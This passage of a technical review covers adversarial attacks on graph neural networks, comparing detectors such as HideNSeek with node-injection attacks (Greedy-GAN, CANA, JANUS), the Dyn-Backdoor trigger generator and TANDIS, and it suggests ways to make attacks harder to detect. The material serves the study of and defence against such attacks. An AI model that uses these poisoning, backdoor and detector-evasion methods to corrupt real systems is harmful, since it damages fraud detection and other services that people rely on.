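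The similarity modification ratio is less likely to miss a small attack because it is based on one target's neighbours instead of the whole network. But it is a simple fixed rule, and the example with three extra neighbours shows how an attacker could get around it.

### HideNSeek

Jo and colleagues propose replacing fixed rules with a learned detector. Their measure, HideNSeek, uses a link scorer called LEO to estimate how likely each link is to belong to the original graph. For each pair of nodes, LEO combines a score from an ordinary GNN, a score from a GNN that works on a graph it has inferred itself, and a direct measure of the nodes' similarity. It learns how much weight to give each score for a particular pair.

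LEO trains on the attacked graph without knowing which links are fake. It treats existing links as positive examples and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative ones. Some positive examples are fake, so LEO leaves out the lowest-scoring links in each training round.

HideNSeek then measures how well the scores separate original links from fake ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen original link scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how rare the fake links are, which lets HideNSeek register small attacks that barely affect a distribution over the whole graph. Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other scorers, including one built on GNNGuard. These are the AUROC values on Cora when the attacks changed 10% of the links:

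| Attack | LEO | Cosine similarity | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.894 | 0.802 | 0.760 |
| DICE | 0.899 | 0.809 | 0.714 |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Structack | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.858 |
| Metattack | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.762 |

Metattack is a poisoning attack that computes gradients through the victim model's training. Across all the networks and attacks, LEO came first in 23 of 28 cases. It did less well against PGD on some networks, such as one of Wikipedia pages about chameleons, where it reached 0.880 while a simple model that used only degrees reached 0.943.

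HideNSeek was harder to bypass than the four older measures, though adaptive attacks could still lower its score. It also gave substantial scores when an attack had added only 2% of the links. Jo and colleagues also used LEO as a defence, removing the links it scored lowest before training a GNN. With one robust GNN, this improved accuracy by up to 12.4% over the best competing filter.

LEO is harder to evade than GraphAttacker's similarity discriminator because it learns what links normally look like from the whole graph instead of a single subgraph. GraphAttacker's similarity-limited version would probably evade LEO better than the diverse version, because similarity is one of LEO's three sources of information. But LEO could still use the other two to detect an adversarial link between similar nodes.

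Finding an attack on one target would be difficult, however good the scorer. Suppose an attack adds six links to Cora, which has 5,278 links by Jo and colleagues' count, and the defender flags the lowest-scoring 5% of the original links, along with any fake links that score as low. That gives about 264 false alarms for at most six fake links. Removing all the flagged links might still protect the target, but an analyst looking for the attacker would have to check many genuine links.

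Jo and colleagues built a similar scorer for attacks on features and compared it with Nettack's rule about which features normally occur together. When Metattack changed 4% of the features on Cora, the learned scorer reached an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.715 for the rule. GraphAttacker does not use that rule. It limits feature changes to a budget, and these changes affect the similarity ratio only through the node representations.

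### Training a generator to make a GNN more robust

A generator that competes with a GNN can also serve the defender. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, train a generator to disrupt a GNN while the GNN learns to withstand the disruption. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, changes the node representations $H$ inside the GNN instead of the graph itself:

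$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\beta}\ L(X, A, W, H + \Delta_H), \qquad \Delta_H = \text{Generator}_{\beta}(H), \qquad \lVert\Delta_H\rVert_p \le \delta_H.$$

Training adjusts the generator's parameters $\beta$ to increase the GNN's loss $L$ and the GNN's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. The limit $\delta_H$ keeps the perturbation small, so the method needs no similarity discriminator. In each cycle of $T$ steps, the GNN updates $T-1$ times and the generator once. The published algorithm has both of them reduce the loss, which would make the generator help the GNN. Yang and colleagues presumably intended the formula, in which the generator increases the loss.

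They chose representations because other changes end up there too. If an attack changes the links by $\Delta_A$, a simplified first layer computes

$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW,$$

so the attack adds $\Delta_A XW$ to the original representations. The same reasoning applies to changes in features and weights. It does not work in reverse, since many disturbances to the representations do not correspond to any real graph. That is no problem for training a defence, but it means that the generator cannot directly produce attacks of the kind GraphAttacker makes. Yang and colleagues also tested a generator that changes links, but it can only delete them, whereas many of the attacks discussed here work mainly by adding links.

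PerturbEmbedding usually improved accuracy on seven networks that were not under attack. The largest gain for a GCN was on a network of Wikipedia pages about squirrels, from 50.72% to 56.52%. On Cora, accuracy rose only from 87.28% to 87.81%. Yang and colleagues report that the method also made the GNNs more robust to up to 30% random extra links and to Metattack and PGD attacks on 5% of the links.

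The generator may not contribute much to the results. When Yang and colleagues replaced its output with random noise, accuracy was higher in 11 of the 21 combinations of network and GNN they tested, and lower in the other 10. These comparisons used clean graphs, where noise can help by preventing overfitting. A trained generator should have more of an advantage against an attacker who has adapted to the defended GNN.

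## Greedy-GAN, CANA and Dyn-Backdoor: GAN-based attacks on single tasks

GraphAttacker alters a graph's existing nodes and links, and it can be switched to another task by swapping its attack discriminator. Greedy-GAN, CANA and Dyn-Backdoor are trained in a similar way, but each targets a single task. Greedy-GAN and CANA add new nodes that mislead a node classifier, and Dyn-Backdoor plants a pattern in a link predictor's training data.

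### Node injection

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes with their own features and links without changing anything already in the graph. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that altering existing links or features can require permissions the attacker lacks. On a social network, for example, an attacker must get into someone else's account to change its links, but anyone can register new accounts. The Ethereum fraudster could likewise open new accounts and make payments from them.

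If the attacker adds $m$ nodes, the matrices become

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B^T \\ B & C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $B$ holds the links between new and existing nodes, $C$ the links among the new nodes, and $X_{\text{fake}}$ the new nodes' features.

Choosing the features gives the attacker a lot of power. In the earlier example with three accounts, a link to $c$, whose feature is −2, lowered the result for $a$ from 1 to −0.07 and removed the fraud flag. A fake account with the same feature would have the same effect. The attacker could also give the fake account a feature of −10, which would lower the result to −3.34, but no real account in the example has a feature close to −10. A defender could find such a node by looking for extreme values, so an injection attack needs realistic features as well as realistic links.

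### Greedy-GAN

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced two injection attacks. The simpler one, Greedy, starts with fake nodes that have no features and no links to other nodes. At each step, it computes the gradient of an attack objective for every link and feature the fake nodes could have, then adds the link and the feature with the largest gradients. If $f_{i,k}$ is the model's score for node $i$ and class $k$, and $y_i$ is the true class, the objective for a set of targets $S$ is

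$$J(A', X') = \sum_{i \in S}\left(\max_k f_{i,k} - f_{i,y_i}\right).$$

As written, the maximum includes the true class, so $J$ stays at 0 for every target that the model still classifies correctly. The formula therefore gives no gradient for a target until the attack on it has worked. The implementation presumably leaves the true class out of the maximum.

Greedy-GAN adds a small discriminator with two fully connected layers. Its input is a single node's features, and its output is the probability that the node is real. The combined objective is

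$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_{\text{fake}}}\ \min_{D}\ \left[J(A', X') + c\,L(D(X'), Y)\right],$$

where $Y$ records which nodes are real and $L$ is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. Updates to the discriminator lower $L$, while the attacker's changes raise both $J$ and $L$. The weight $c$ sets how much realism counts compared with damage. Each round of training consists of 100 greedy changes followed by 10 discriminator updates.

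Greedy-GAN has no generator network. It edits the matrix entries directly, so they are always 0 or 1 without rounding. The discriminator receives no information about links. Wang and colleagues checked the graph's structure separately, using the degree distribution and the number of connected components.

In the main experiment, they attacked 100 random nodes at once by adding 2.5% more nodes with an average of 10 links each. On Cora, that is about 68 fake nodes and 680 links, or one-eighth of the original number of links. They tested both the symmetric GCN described at the start and a row-wise version, which gives all of a node's neighbours the same weight. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on the targets and the F1 score of a classifier that tried to detect the fake nodes (1 is perfect).

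| | Cora, row-wise | Cora, symmetric | Citeseer, row-wise | Citeseer, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 84% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy, random fake nodes | 77% | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Accuracy, Greedy | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Accuracy, Greedy-GAN | 5% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Detection F1, Greedy | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Detection F1, Greedy-GAN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

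The discriminator made the fake nodes harder to detect while weakening the attack very little, if at all. With 100 targets, the differences in accuracy between Greedy and Greedy-GAN amounted to only one to six nodes. The results were more mixed when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class. On Cora, the discriminator raised the success rate from 69% to 76% against the row-wise GCN but lowered it from 66% to 53% against the symmetric one.

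Greedy-GAN sometimes does better than Greedy, which is odd because it has an extra constraint. Wang and colleagues suggest that Greedy gets stuck, for example by repeatedly adding and removing the same link, and that the discriminator's loss makes the search smoother. In the published algorithms, however, only Greedy-GAN can remove links and features, which could also explain the improvement.

The detection scores probably overstate how stealthy Greedy-GAN is, because Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on randomly generated fake nodes. A defender who trained one on Greedy-GAN's own output might detect many more of its fake nodes.

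The main experiment used $c = 0.1$. Wang and colleagues also varied $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000 on Cora. Accuracy stayed between 4% and 8% for values up to 10, and rose to 33% at 1,000. The damage term $J$ adds up score differences over 100 targets, while the realism term $L$ is a classification loss. Because their scales differ, $J$ may still dominate at $c = 10$, although Wang and colleagues treat $c = 1$ as the point above which realism matters more than damage. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it shows how much a higher $c$ weakens the attack but not how much it improves realism.

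Both attacks also work when the owner retrains the model on the altered graph. The retrained GCN correctly classified at most 11% of the 100 targets. Well-connected nodes were harder to mislead, as with other attacks. In one run of Greedy-GAN on Citeseer without retraining, the GCN kept its perfect accuracy on nodes with more than 20 links, but correctly classified only about 4% of nodes with five or fewer links.

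Greedy-GAN needs a group of targets. For a single target, Wang and colleagues added only three fake nodes, too few to train a discriminator without overfitting, so they used Greedy alone. On a large network of Reddit posts, fake nodes cut accuracy on single targets from 98% to 7%, while changing existing links instead left it at 95%. They attribute the drop to Reddit's continuous features, which make it easier for a fake node to introduce something new. The freedom to choose new features can also make fake nodes easy to detect.

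### CANA's discriminator and diversity term

In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured how much detection weakens an attack. They tested G-NIA, which trains a neural network to produce malicious nodes. On ogbn-products, a network linking Amazon products that people buy together, G-NIA made the undefended model misclassify about 99% of the targets. But anomaly detectors identified 98% of the injected nodes, and removing the detected nodes reduced the misclassification rate to 21 to 25%, no higher than without an attack.

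Their answer, CANA, is an add-on for existing injection attacks. Its discriminator evaluates each injected node together with its ego network, which contains the node, its neighbours within two links, and all their features. The discriminator is a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, so it can register how many neighbours a node has. Let $G_v$ be the ego network of a real node $v$, and $G'_u$ that of an injected node $u$. The discriminator minimises

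$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{v}\log D(G_v) - \mathbb{E}_{u}\log\left(1 - D(G'_u)\right),$$

and the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha L_{\text{cam}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}.$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ is a surrogate model's probability for the target's true class minus its highest probability for any other class. The camouflage loss is

$$L_{\text{cam}} = -\mathbb{E}_{u}\log D(G'_u),$$

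which is low when the discriminator classifies the injected nodes' ego networks as real. Unlike GraphAttacker's version, it has the form that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice.

The discriminator evaluates one ego network at a time and cannot register that the same one has appeared a hundred times. The attack could therefore get a low camouflage loss by injecting many copies of one convincing node, which a detector could find as a dense cluster. The diversity term discourages this:

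$$L_{\text{div}} = -\mathbb{E}_{u,w}\sum_{l}\left\lVert R^{l}(G'_u) - R^{l}(G'_w)\right\rVert.$$

$R^l$ is the representation of an ego network in layer $l$ of a separately trained GIN, and $u$ and $w$ are two injected nodes. The loss falls as the injected nodes' representations move apart.

To add CANA to another attack, the attacker keeps that attack's loss and its method of choosing links and features, then adds the other two loss terms. The attack must be able to learn from their gradients, so CANA would not work with a fixed rule such as DICE. Tao and colleagues tested it with G-NIA, PGD and TDGIA, the last of which selects vulnerable places in the graph before optimising the new nodes' features. CANA increased G-NIA's training time on ogbn-products from 61 to 201 minutes, and PGD's from about 13 seconds to almost two minutes.

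### Measuring camouflage

Tao and colleagues used three measures, all of which are lower for better camouflage:

- Closest attribute distance (CAD) is the average distance between an injected node's features and those of the most similar original node.
- Smoothness is the average distance between a node's features and those of its neighbours.
- Graph Fréchet distance (GraphFD) compares the ego networks of all injected nodes with those of all normal nodes.

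For GraphFD, they summarise the representations of each group by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the representations vary, and compute

$$\text{GraphFD} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_m\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_m - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for the real nodes and $m$ for the malicious ones. If each representation were a single number, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real nodes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack injects identical nodes that all sit at 0. The means match, but GraphFD is 1 because the injected nodes have no variation. CAD would miss the problem, since exact copies of one real node have a CAD of 0.

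On ogbn-products, the three measures for G-NIA were:

| | CAD | Smoothness | GraphFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nodes | 0.73 | 0.96 | – |
| G-NIA | 23.44 | 24.36 | 26,750 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 9.63 | 10.51 | 5,067 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 1.46 | 2.06 | 99.7 |

HAO is an earlier add-on that encourages injected nodes to resemble their neighbours. Nodes injected with CANA resembled the original nodes much more closely than those injected with HAO. The fall in GraphFD is the least surprising result, because CANA's discriminator trains the attack to match almost the same distribution that GraphFD measures. The falls in CAD and smoothness are stronger evidence of the resemblance, since CANA does not optimise either directly.

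### CANA against detectors and defences

Tao and colleagues tested the attacks against five anomaly detectors, which remove suspicious nodes before the model classifies the rest. They also used two defences that keep all nodes, GNNGuard and FLAG (a form of adversarial training). The table gives the share of targets misclassified on a network of Reddit posts.

| Attack | Five detectors | FLAG | GNNGuard |
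|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| PGD | 10–15% | 18% | 25% |
| PGD with HAO | 12–14% | 16% | 52% |
| PGD with CANA | 38–46% | 23% | 35% |
| TDGIA | 11–20% | 20% | 26% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 8–9% | 16% | 50% |
| TDGIA with CANA | 24–34% | 17% | 26% |
| G-NIA | 8% | 23% | 18% |
| G-NIA with HAO | 8–9% | 11% | 15% |
| G-NIA with CANA | 45–51% | 36% | 24% |

CANA greatly improved every attack against the detectors, but its results against FLAG and GNNGuard were mixed. For PGD and TDGIA, HAO did far better than CANA against GNNGuard, which makes sense because HAO optimises the similarity between neighbours that GNNGuard relies on. On ogbn-products, adding CANA to TDGIA made the attack less effective against both defences.

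The detectors had not been trained on CANA's output. A defender who knew about CANA could train a similar discriminator on its injected nodes. Tao and colleagues also targeted 20% of the nodes and injected one new node for each, so the network grew by a fifth. An analyst might notice that growth even if every new node looked normal.

The results of an ablation study on how much the GAN contributes are confusing. With G-NIA on ogbn-products, the average misclassification rate across all detectors and defences was 50.92% for the full method, 48.87% without the camouflage loss and 33.70% without the diversity loss. These figures suggest that the discriminator hardly matters, yet Tao and colleagues conclude that the camouflage loss is more important than the diversity loss. The two labels may have been swapped, because pushing injected nodes apart would not make them look normal, and performance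 hardly changed when Tao and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1.

*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei et al., 2025) argues that CANA is too local, because many injections that each look normal can still add up to an unusual graph. Its GAN-based attack, also called JANUS, gives the generator a set of codes that describe broader structural patterns. It also trains a network to recover the codes from the altered subgraph, so that the generator's output depends on them. A separate loss keeps each injected node's features close to those of well-connected nodes near the target.

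They retested TDGIA on ogbn-products with up to seven links per injected node, compared with three in CANA's experiments. This time CANA raised TDGIA's misclassification rate, from 75.7% to 82.2% against FLAG and from 80.5% to 84.1% against GNNGuard. HAO raised it to 87.3% and 90.9%, and JANUS to 98.1% and 93.2%. Whether CANA helps against these defences therefore seems to depend on the attack budget, but in both papers TDGIA did better against GNNGuard with HAO than with CANA.

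Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, create realistic nodes without a discriminator. They copy the features of the node under attack, then change a fixed number of them, using the victim model's answers to decide which. On Cora, with 5% more nodes, their attack cut accuracy to about 82% on both defended and undefended models. TDGIA left accuracy at 90% on undefended models and 98% on defended ones. Adding HAO changed these figures to 93% and 91%, so HAO's realism weakened the attack when there was no defence to evade.

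### How a backdoor works

A backdoor attack teaches a model to give an answer the attacker has chosen when the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to the input. The attacks described so far instead exploit weaknesses that a model already has or damage its training so that it makes more errors. To create the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training data and pairs it with the chosen answer, so the model learns to associate the two. This requires access to the training data as well as the input, whereas an evasion attack needs access only to the input. But the backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

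Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Dyn-Backdoor*, applied this idea to dynamic link prediction. Here the model receives a sequence of snapshots of a changing network and predicts the links in the next one. If each snapshot held a week of Ethereum payments, for example, the model would predict who pays whom next week. Let $S$ be a clean sequence, $\hat{S}$ the same sequence with a trigger $g$, and $e$ the target link. The backdoored model $\hat{f}$ should satisfy

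$$\hat{f}(\hat{S}, e) = \hat{t}, \qquad \hat{f}(S) = f(S), \qquad |g| \le m,$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the attacker's chosen answer (link or no link), $f$ is a model trained on clean data, and $m$ is the largest number of links the trigger may modify.

### Dyn-Backdoor's generator, gradient step and filter

The generator has three parts. An encoder compresses the input for each snapshot. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, combines the results over time. A decoder then outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each node in each snapshot. These values form the initial trigger, which replaces the links directly related to the target link. The generator's input consists of zeros, although Chen and colleagues call it noise, so the triggers can vary only because the generator's weights change during training.

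The initial trigger can be large, and the gradient step reduces it. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each link and keeps the $m = tNT$ links with the largest absolute gradients, where $N$ is the number of nodes, $T$ the number of snapshots and $t$ a chosen ratio. With $t = 0.05$, a network of 167 employees gets an average of about 8 trigger links per snapshot, and one of 2,029 people gets about 101. Because the step ranks links separately, it may discard a link that matters only in combination with others.

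The link predictor itself serves as the attack discriminator. The generator's loss is

$$L_{\text{all}} = L_{\text{atk}} + \beta L_r.$$

$L_{\text{atk}}$ is the squared difference between the prediction for the target link and the attacker's chosen answer, and $L_r$ measures errors in the rest of the predicted network. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. In a backdoor attack, the generator and the attack discriminator have largely aligned objectives, although Chen and colleagues describe their training as a competition. Training on the poisoned data teaches the link predictor to respond to the trigger, which also lowers the generator's loss.

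Training produces many triggers, and the filter sorts them by $L_{\text{all}}$ and selects the lowest. Chen and colleagues call this sorting step a "filter discriminator", but Dyn-Backdoor has no network that compares altered graphs with real ones. Its stealth therefore depends on the size limit and on keeping the model's other predictions accurate.

### Dyn-Backdoor's results

Chen and colleagues tested five link predictors on two email networks, a network of physical contacts and an online student forum. They tried to hide 50 links that the clean model predicted with more than 90% confidence. They also tried to make the model predict 50 absent links that it had rated below 10%. They poisoned 5% of the training data.

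Chen and colleagues report a success rate of more than 90%, but there are clear exceptions. On the larger email network, Dyn-Backdoor hid links from the model DynRNN only 45.5% of the time, while a simpler baseline that took its trigger from the gradients of a single training epoch succeeded 97% of the time. They suggest that the generator has difficulty finding effective triggers in a large, sparse network. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of a clean model.

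They also made triggers with one link predictor and used them to poison another. These are the success rates for hiding links in the smaller email network:

| Trigger made with | DDNE | DynAE | DynRNN | DynAERNN | E-LSTM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100% | 95% | 92% | 27% | 44% |
| DynAE | 99% | 100% | 92% | 27% | 25% |
| DynRNN | 98% | 95% | 97% | 42% | 24% |
| DynAERNN | 85% | 36% | 54% | 63% | 15% |
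| E-LSTM-D | 95% | 73% | 85% | 34% | 75% |

How well triggers transferred between models depended heavily on the victim model. Every trigger worked well against DDNE, but triggers made for other models never succeeded in more than 44% of attempts against DynAERNN or E-LSTM-D. These two models were also harder to attack directly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their having more layers. Transfer was better for invented links, with success rates of 47% to 99%.

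### Detecting triggers

A trigger generator without a realism loss tends to produce unusual patterns, because a model learns to link unusual patterns to an answer more easily than ordinary ones. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defence can filter out unusual triggers in node classification. On Pubmed, two earlier attacks, GTA and UGBA, succeeded on 86.6% and 92.3% of targets. The defence trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the graph and removed the 3% of samples it reconstructed worst. Both success rates fell to zero, and accuracy on clean nodes barely changed.

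That result doesn't carry over directly to Dyn-Backdoor, because those triggers were small groups of new nodes with their own features and Dyn-Backdoor's consist only of links. But Dyn-Backdoor's loss doesn't penalise unusual links either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' attack trains its trigger generator against an outlier detector, much as CANA trains injected nodes against a discriminator.

Other researchers have combined node injection with backdoors. *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses injected nodes to attack link prediction on static graphs. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* warns that single-node triggers leave noticeable anomalies in the graph's structure.

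### Which parts could work for other tasks

The discriminators of the four attacks differ mainly in how much of the graph they take as input.

| Attack | Input to the similarity discriminator | Part that depends on the task | How the attack enforces realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAttacker | One whole subgraph, as a list of numbers | Attack discriminator | Loss during training, then pass-or-fail checks |
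| Greedy-GAN | One node's features | Objective $J$ and the GCN it uses | Loss for features, cap on changes |
| CANA | A node's ego network | Attack loss and surrogate model | Loss during training, within the original attack's budget |
| Dyn-Backdoor | None | Link predictor, loss and LSTM | Size limit on each trigger |

The discriminators of Greedy-GAN and CANA do not use class labels, so an attacker could reuse them for another task on the same graph. To attack link prediction with CANA, for example, the attacker would replace $L_{\text{atk}}$ with a loss for the target link and use a link predictor as the surrogate. This would make CANA task-adaptable in the same sense as GraphAttacker, but Tao and colleagues tested only node classification and left other tasks to future work. Graph classification would be harder. In a molecule of 30 atoms, a two-link neighbourhood can cover much of the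 graph, and an injected node would be an extra atom that has to be chemically plausible.

CANA's discriminator would also improve GraphAttacker, because it learns from many real neighbourhoods instead of a single subgraph and its output does not depend on node order. GraphAttacker could use it to check whether the target's altered neighbourhood looks like those of other nodes. The attacker would still have to train a new generator for every target. G-NIA avoids this by training its network on other nodes and applying it to the targets, and CANA keeps that advantage.

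CANA's realism loss steers the attack towards normal-looking changes, but a strong enough attack signal can outweigh it. The right weight for this loss may also vary between graphs. CANA could therefore add GraphAttacker's similarity limit as a final test.

Dyn-Backdoor's gradient step and filter would work with any differentiable task model, although its LSTM is useful only for graphs that change over time. The step and filter could help GraphAttacker, which stops at the first successful graph and often changes more links than it needs to. The gradient step could remove the least useful changes before the final check, and the filter could then choose the successful graph with the fewest modified links from GraphAttacker's 20 attempts.

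## TANDIS: attacking a node when the task is unknown

The GAN-based attacks all train against a model of the task they target. An attacker could instead damage the node representations that many tasks share. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) tried this on DeepWalk, and TANDIS later applied a similar idea to single nodes and GNNs.

### Damaging embeddings in general

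DeepWalk in effect builds a matrix of how often nodes occur near each other on random walks, then compresses it to $K$ numbers per node, called an embedding. If $\sigma_p$ are the matrix's singular values in decreasing order, the information lost in the compression is

$$L = \left(\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack poisons the graph by changing links to increase $L$, and it needs no labels. On the political blogs, adding 6% more links cut node classification performance by more than 23%. A larger loss did not always mean more damage. Among the simple baseline rules, the one based on degrees raised the loss most but was not the most harmful to classification.

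Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the general attack only on node classification. For link prediction they designed a separate attack, which lowered the predictor's score on chosen pairs by almost 10% after changing about 12.5% of Cora's links. A third version, which targets the classification of single nodes, misled the classifier on 77.89% of Cora's nodes, compared with 33.64% for random changes. They call the general loss suboptimal when the attacker knows the target or task.

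*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) tested the general attack on both tasks. It also introduced CLGA, which flips links to disrupt a model that learns without labels by matching two randomly altered copies of a graph. The table shows how DeepWalk performed on Cora as the attacks changed more links.

| Attack | Node accuracy, 1% changed | Node accuracy, 10% changed | Link AUC, 1% changed | Link AUC, 10% changed |
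|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 68.3% | 62.8% | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| CLGA | 67.2% | 63.8% | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| Metattack | 67.7% | 55.5% | 0.878 | 0.832 |

Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack lowered node classification accuracy by 5.5 points as the budget grew, but barely affected link prediction. Metattack, which uses class labels and targets node classification, did the most damage to both tasks. Evidently, an attack built for one task can do more damage across several tasks than an attack built for no specific task.

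### Neighbourhood distortion

TANDIS (Targeted Attack via Neighborhood DIStortion) is an evasion attack on a single node. Sharma and colleagues first called it GRAND and published it as TANDIS in 2023. They reason that GNNs compute a node's representation from its neighbourhood, so changing the neighbourhood should affect any prediction that uses the representation.

Let $N_G^k(t)$ be the set of nodes within $k$ links of the target $t$, including $t$ itself. The distortion caused by changing graph $G$ to $G'$ is the Jaccard distance between the old and new neighbourhoods:

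$$\delta(t,G,G') = 1 - \frac{|N_G^k(t) \cap N_{G'}^k(t)|}{|N_G^k(t) \cup N_{G'}^k(t)|}.$$

It is 0 if the neighbourhood contains the same nodes as before, and approaches 1 as fewer of them remain among many new ones. With a budget of $B$ link changes, the objective is

$$\max_{G'}\ \delta(t,G,G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A_G - A_{G'}\rVert_1 \le B.$$

The factor of ½ is there because each link appears twice in the adjacency matrix.

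Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for $k=2$. Sharma and colleagues prove this using Set Cover, the known hard problem of deciding whether $b$ sets from a given list together contain all $n$ items. They make a node for every set and every item, link each set to its items, and add a target with no links. The attacker may change links only among the target and the set nodes. Linking the target to a set brings that set and all its items within two links of the target. With $b$ changes, the neighbourhood can therefore grow to $1+b+n$ nodes only if $b$ sets cover every item. A fast exact method for maximising distortion would also solve Set Cover quickly, and no fast method for Set Cover is known.

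The published proof treats the isolated target's original neighbourhood as empty. A single new link would then give a distortion of 1, and the argument would fail. The argument works if the target counts as part of its own neighbourhood, as in the definition above, because the distortion is then $1 - 1/|N_{G'}^2(t)|$ and rises with each node added to the neighbourhood.

### Choosing links with a GIN and Q-learning

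TANDIS trains two networks. The first is a GIN, the type of GNN in CANA's discriminator. Here it learns, without labels, to give nodes similar representations if they occur on the same random walks. Its inputs are node identities instead of features. Let $Z'_u$ be node $u$'s representation in the altered graph. TANDIS replaces the Jaccard distance with

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{|N_G^k(t)|}\sum_{u \in N_G^k(t)}\lVert Z'_t - Z'_u\rVert - \frac{1}{|N_{G'}^k(t)|}\sum_{u \in N_{G'}^k(t)}\lVert Z'_t - Z'_u\rVert,$$

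which is large when the target has moved away from its old neighbours and towards its new ones.

The second network chooses which links to add or remove between the target and other nodes. Like RL-S2V, it uses Q-learning to estimate the future reward of each possible change, but the reward comes from distortion instead of the victim's errors. After training, TANDIS no longer needs the GIN. It runs the second network once per change and makes the change with the highest estimate.

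An example with five accounts shows how TANDIS makes a choice. Suppose that $t$ is linked to $a$, $a$ is linked to $b$, and $c$ and $d$ are linked to each other. With $k=2$, the original neighbourhood of $t$ is $\{t,a,b\}$. In the table, the reward is the Jaccard distortion, the attacker can make two changes, and the second reward is multiplied by an illustrative 0.8 because it comes later.

| First change | Distortion | Best second change | Distortion after both | Estimated value |
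|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $t$–$a$ | 0.67 | Add $t$–$c$ | 0.80 | 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.77 |
| Add $t$–$c$ | 0.40 | Remove $t$–$a$ | 0.80 | 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.72 |
| Add $t$–$b$ | 0 | Add $t$–$c$ | 0.40 | 0 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 |

A well-trained network would first remove $t$–$a$, leaving $t$ with no links, and then link $t$ to $c$. Adding $t$–$b$ as the second change instead would bring back both $a$ and $b$ and return the distortion to 0. Greedy searches are usually guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value on well-behaved problems, but that guarantee does not apply here because adding links can undo progress. The Ethereum fraudster, who cannot delete payments, could reach a distortion of only 0.40 in this example.

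A direct greedy search on $\hat\delta$ did about 20% more damage than TANDIS in a test on 10 targets, but took more than 10,000 times as long.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker has the graph on which the victim will make predictions, including its links and node features. The attacker chooses the target and, within a fixed budget, can change links only among the target and a set of accessible nodes, such as accounts the attacker controls.

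The attacker does not know the task, the type of GNN, its weights, the class labels or the victim's predictions, and makes no queries.

Even without knowing the task, the attacker has to know which node matters, and TANDIS assumes that the task depends on that node's neighbourhood. In the link prediction tests, for instance, the target was one end of each link under attack.

### Results

Sharma and colleagues tested TANDIS on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed with three tasks: node classification, link prediction and pairwise node classification, in which the model predicts whether two nodes belong to the same class. They left out graph classification, so TANDIS covers only two of GraphAttacker's three tasks.

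The victim models were a GCN, GraphSAGE, a graph attention network (GAT), GNNGuard and P-GNN, which represents nodes partly by their position in the graph. The main baselines were RL-S2V and GF-Attack. Sharma and colleagues used the GCN version of GF-Attack against every victim model and trained RL-S2V on a surrogate GCN.

The TANDIS paper leaves out Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack because it poisons training data, and adds that GF-Attack beats an evasion version of it. Chang and colleagues had compared the two attacks on Cora, changing a single link. GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by 7.60 points, while Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attack lowered it by 3.62. On DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did slightly better, lowering accuracy by 6.29 points compared with 5.31 for GF-Attack.

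The next table gives the percentage by which node classification accuracy fell on Cora, relative to accuracy before the attack.

| Changes | Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GNNGuard | P-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RL-S2V | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 1 | GF-Attack | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
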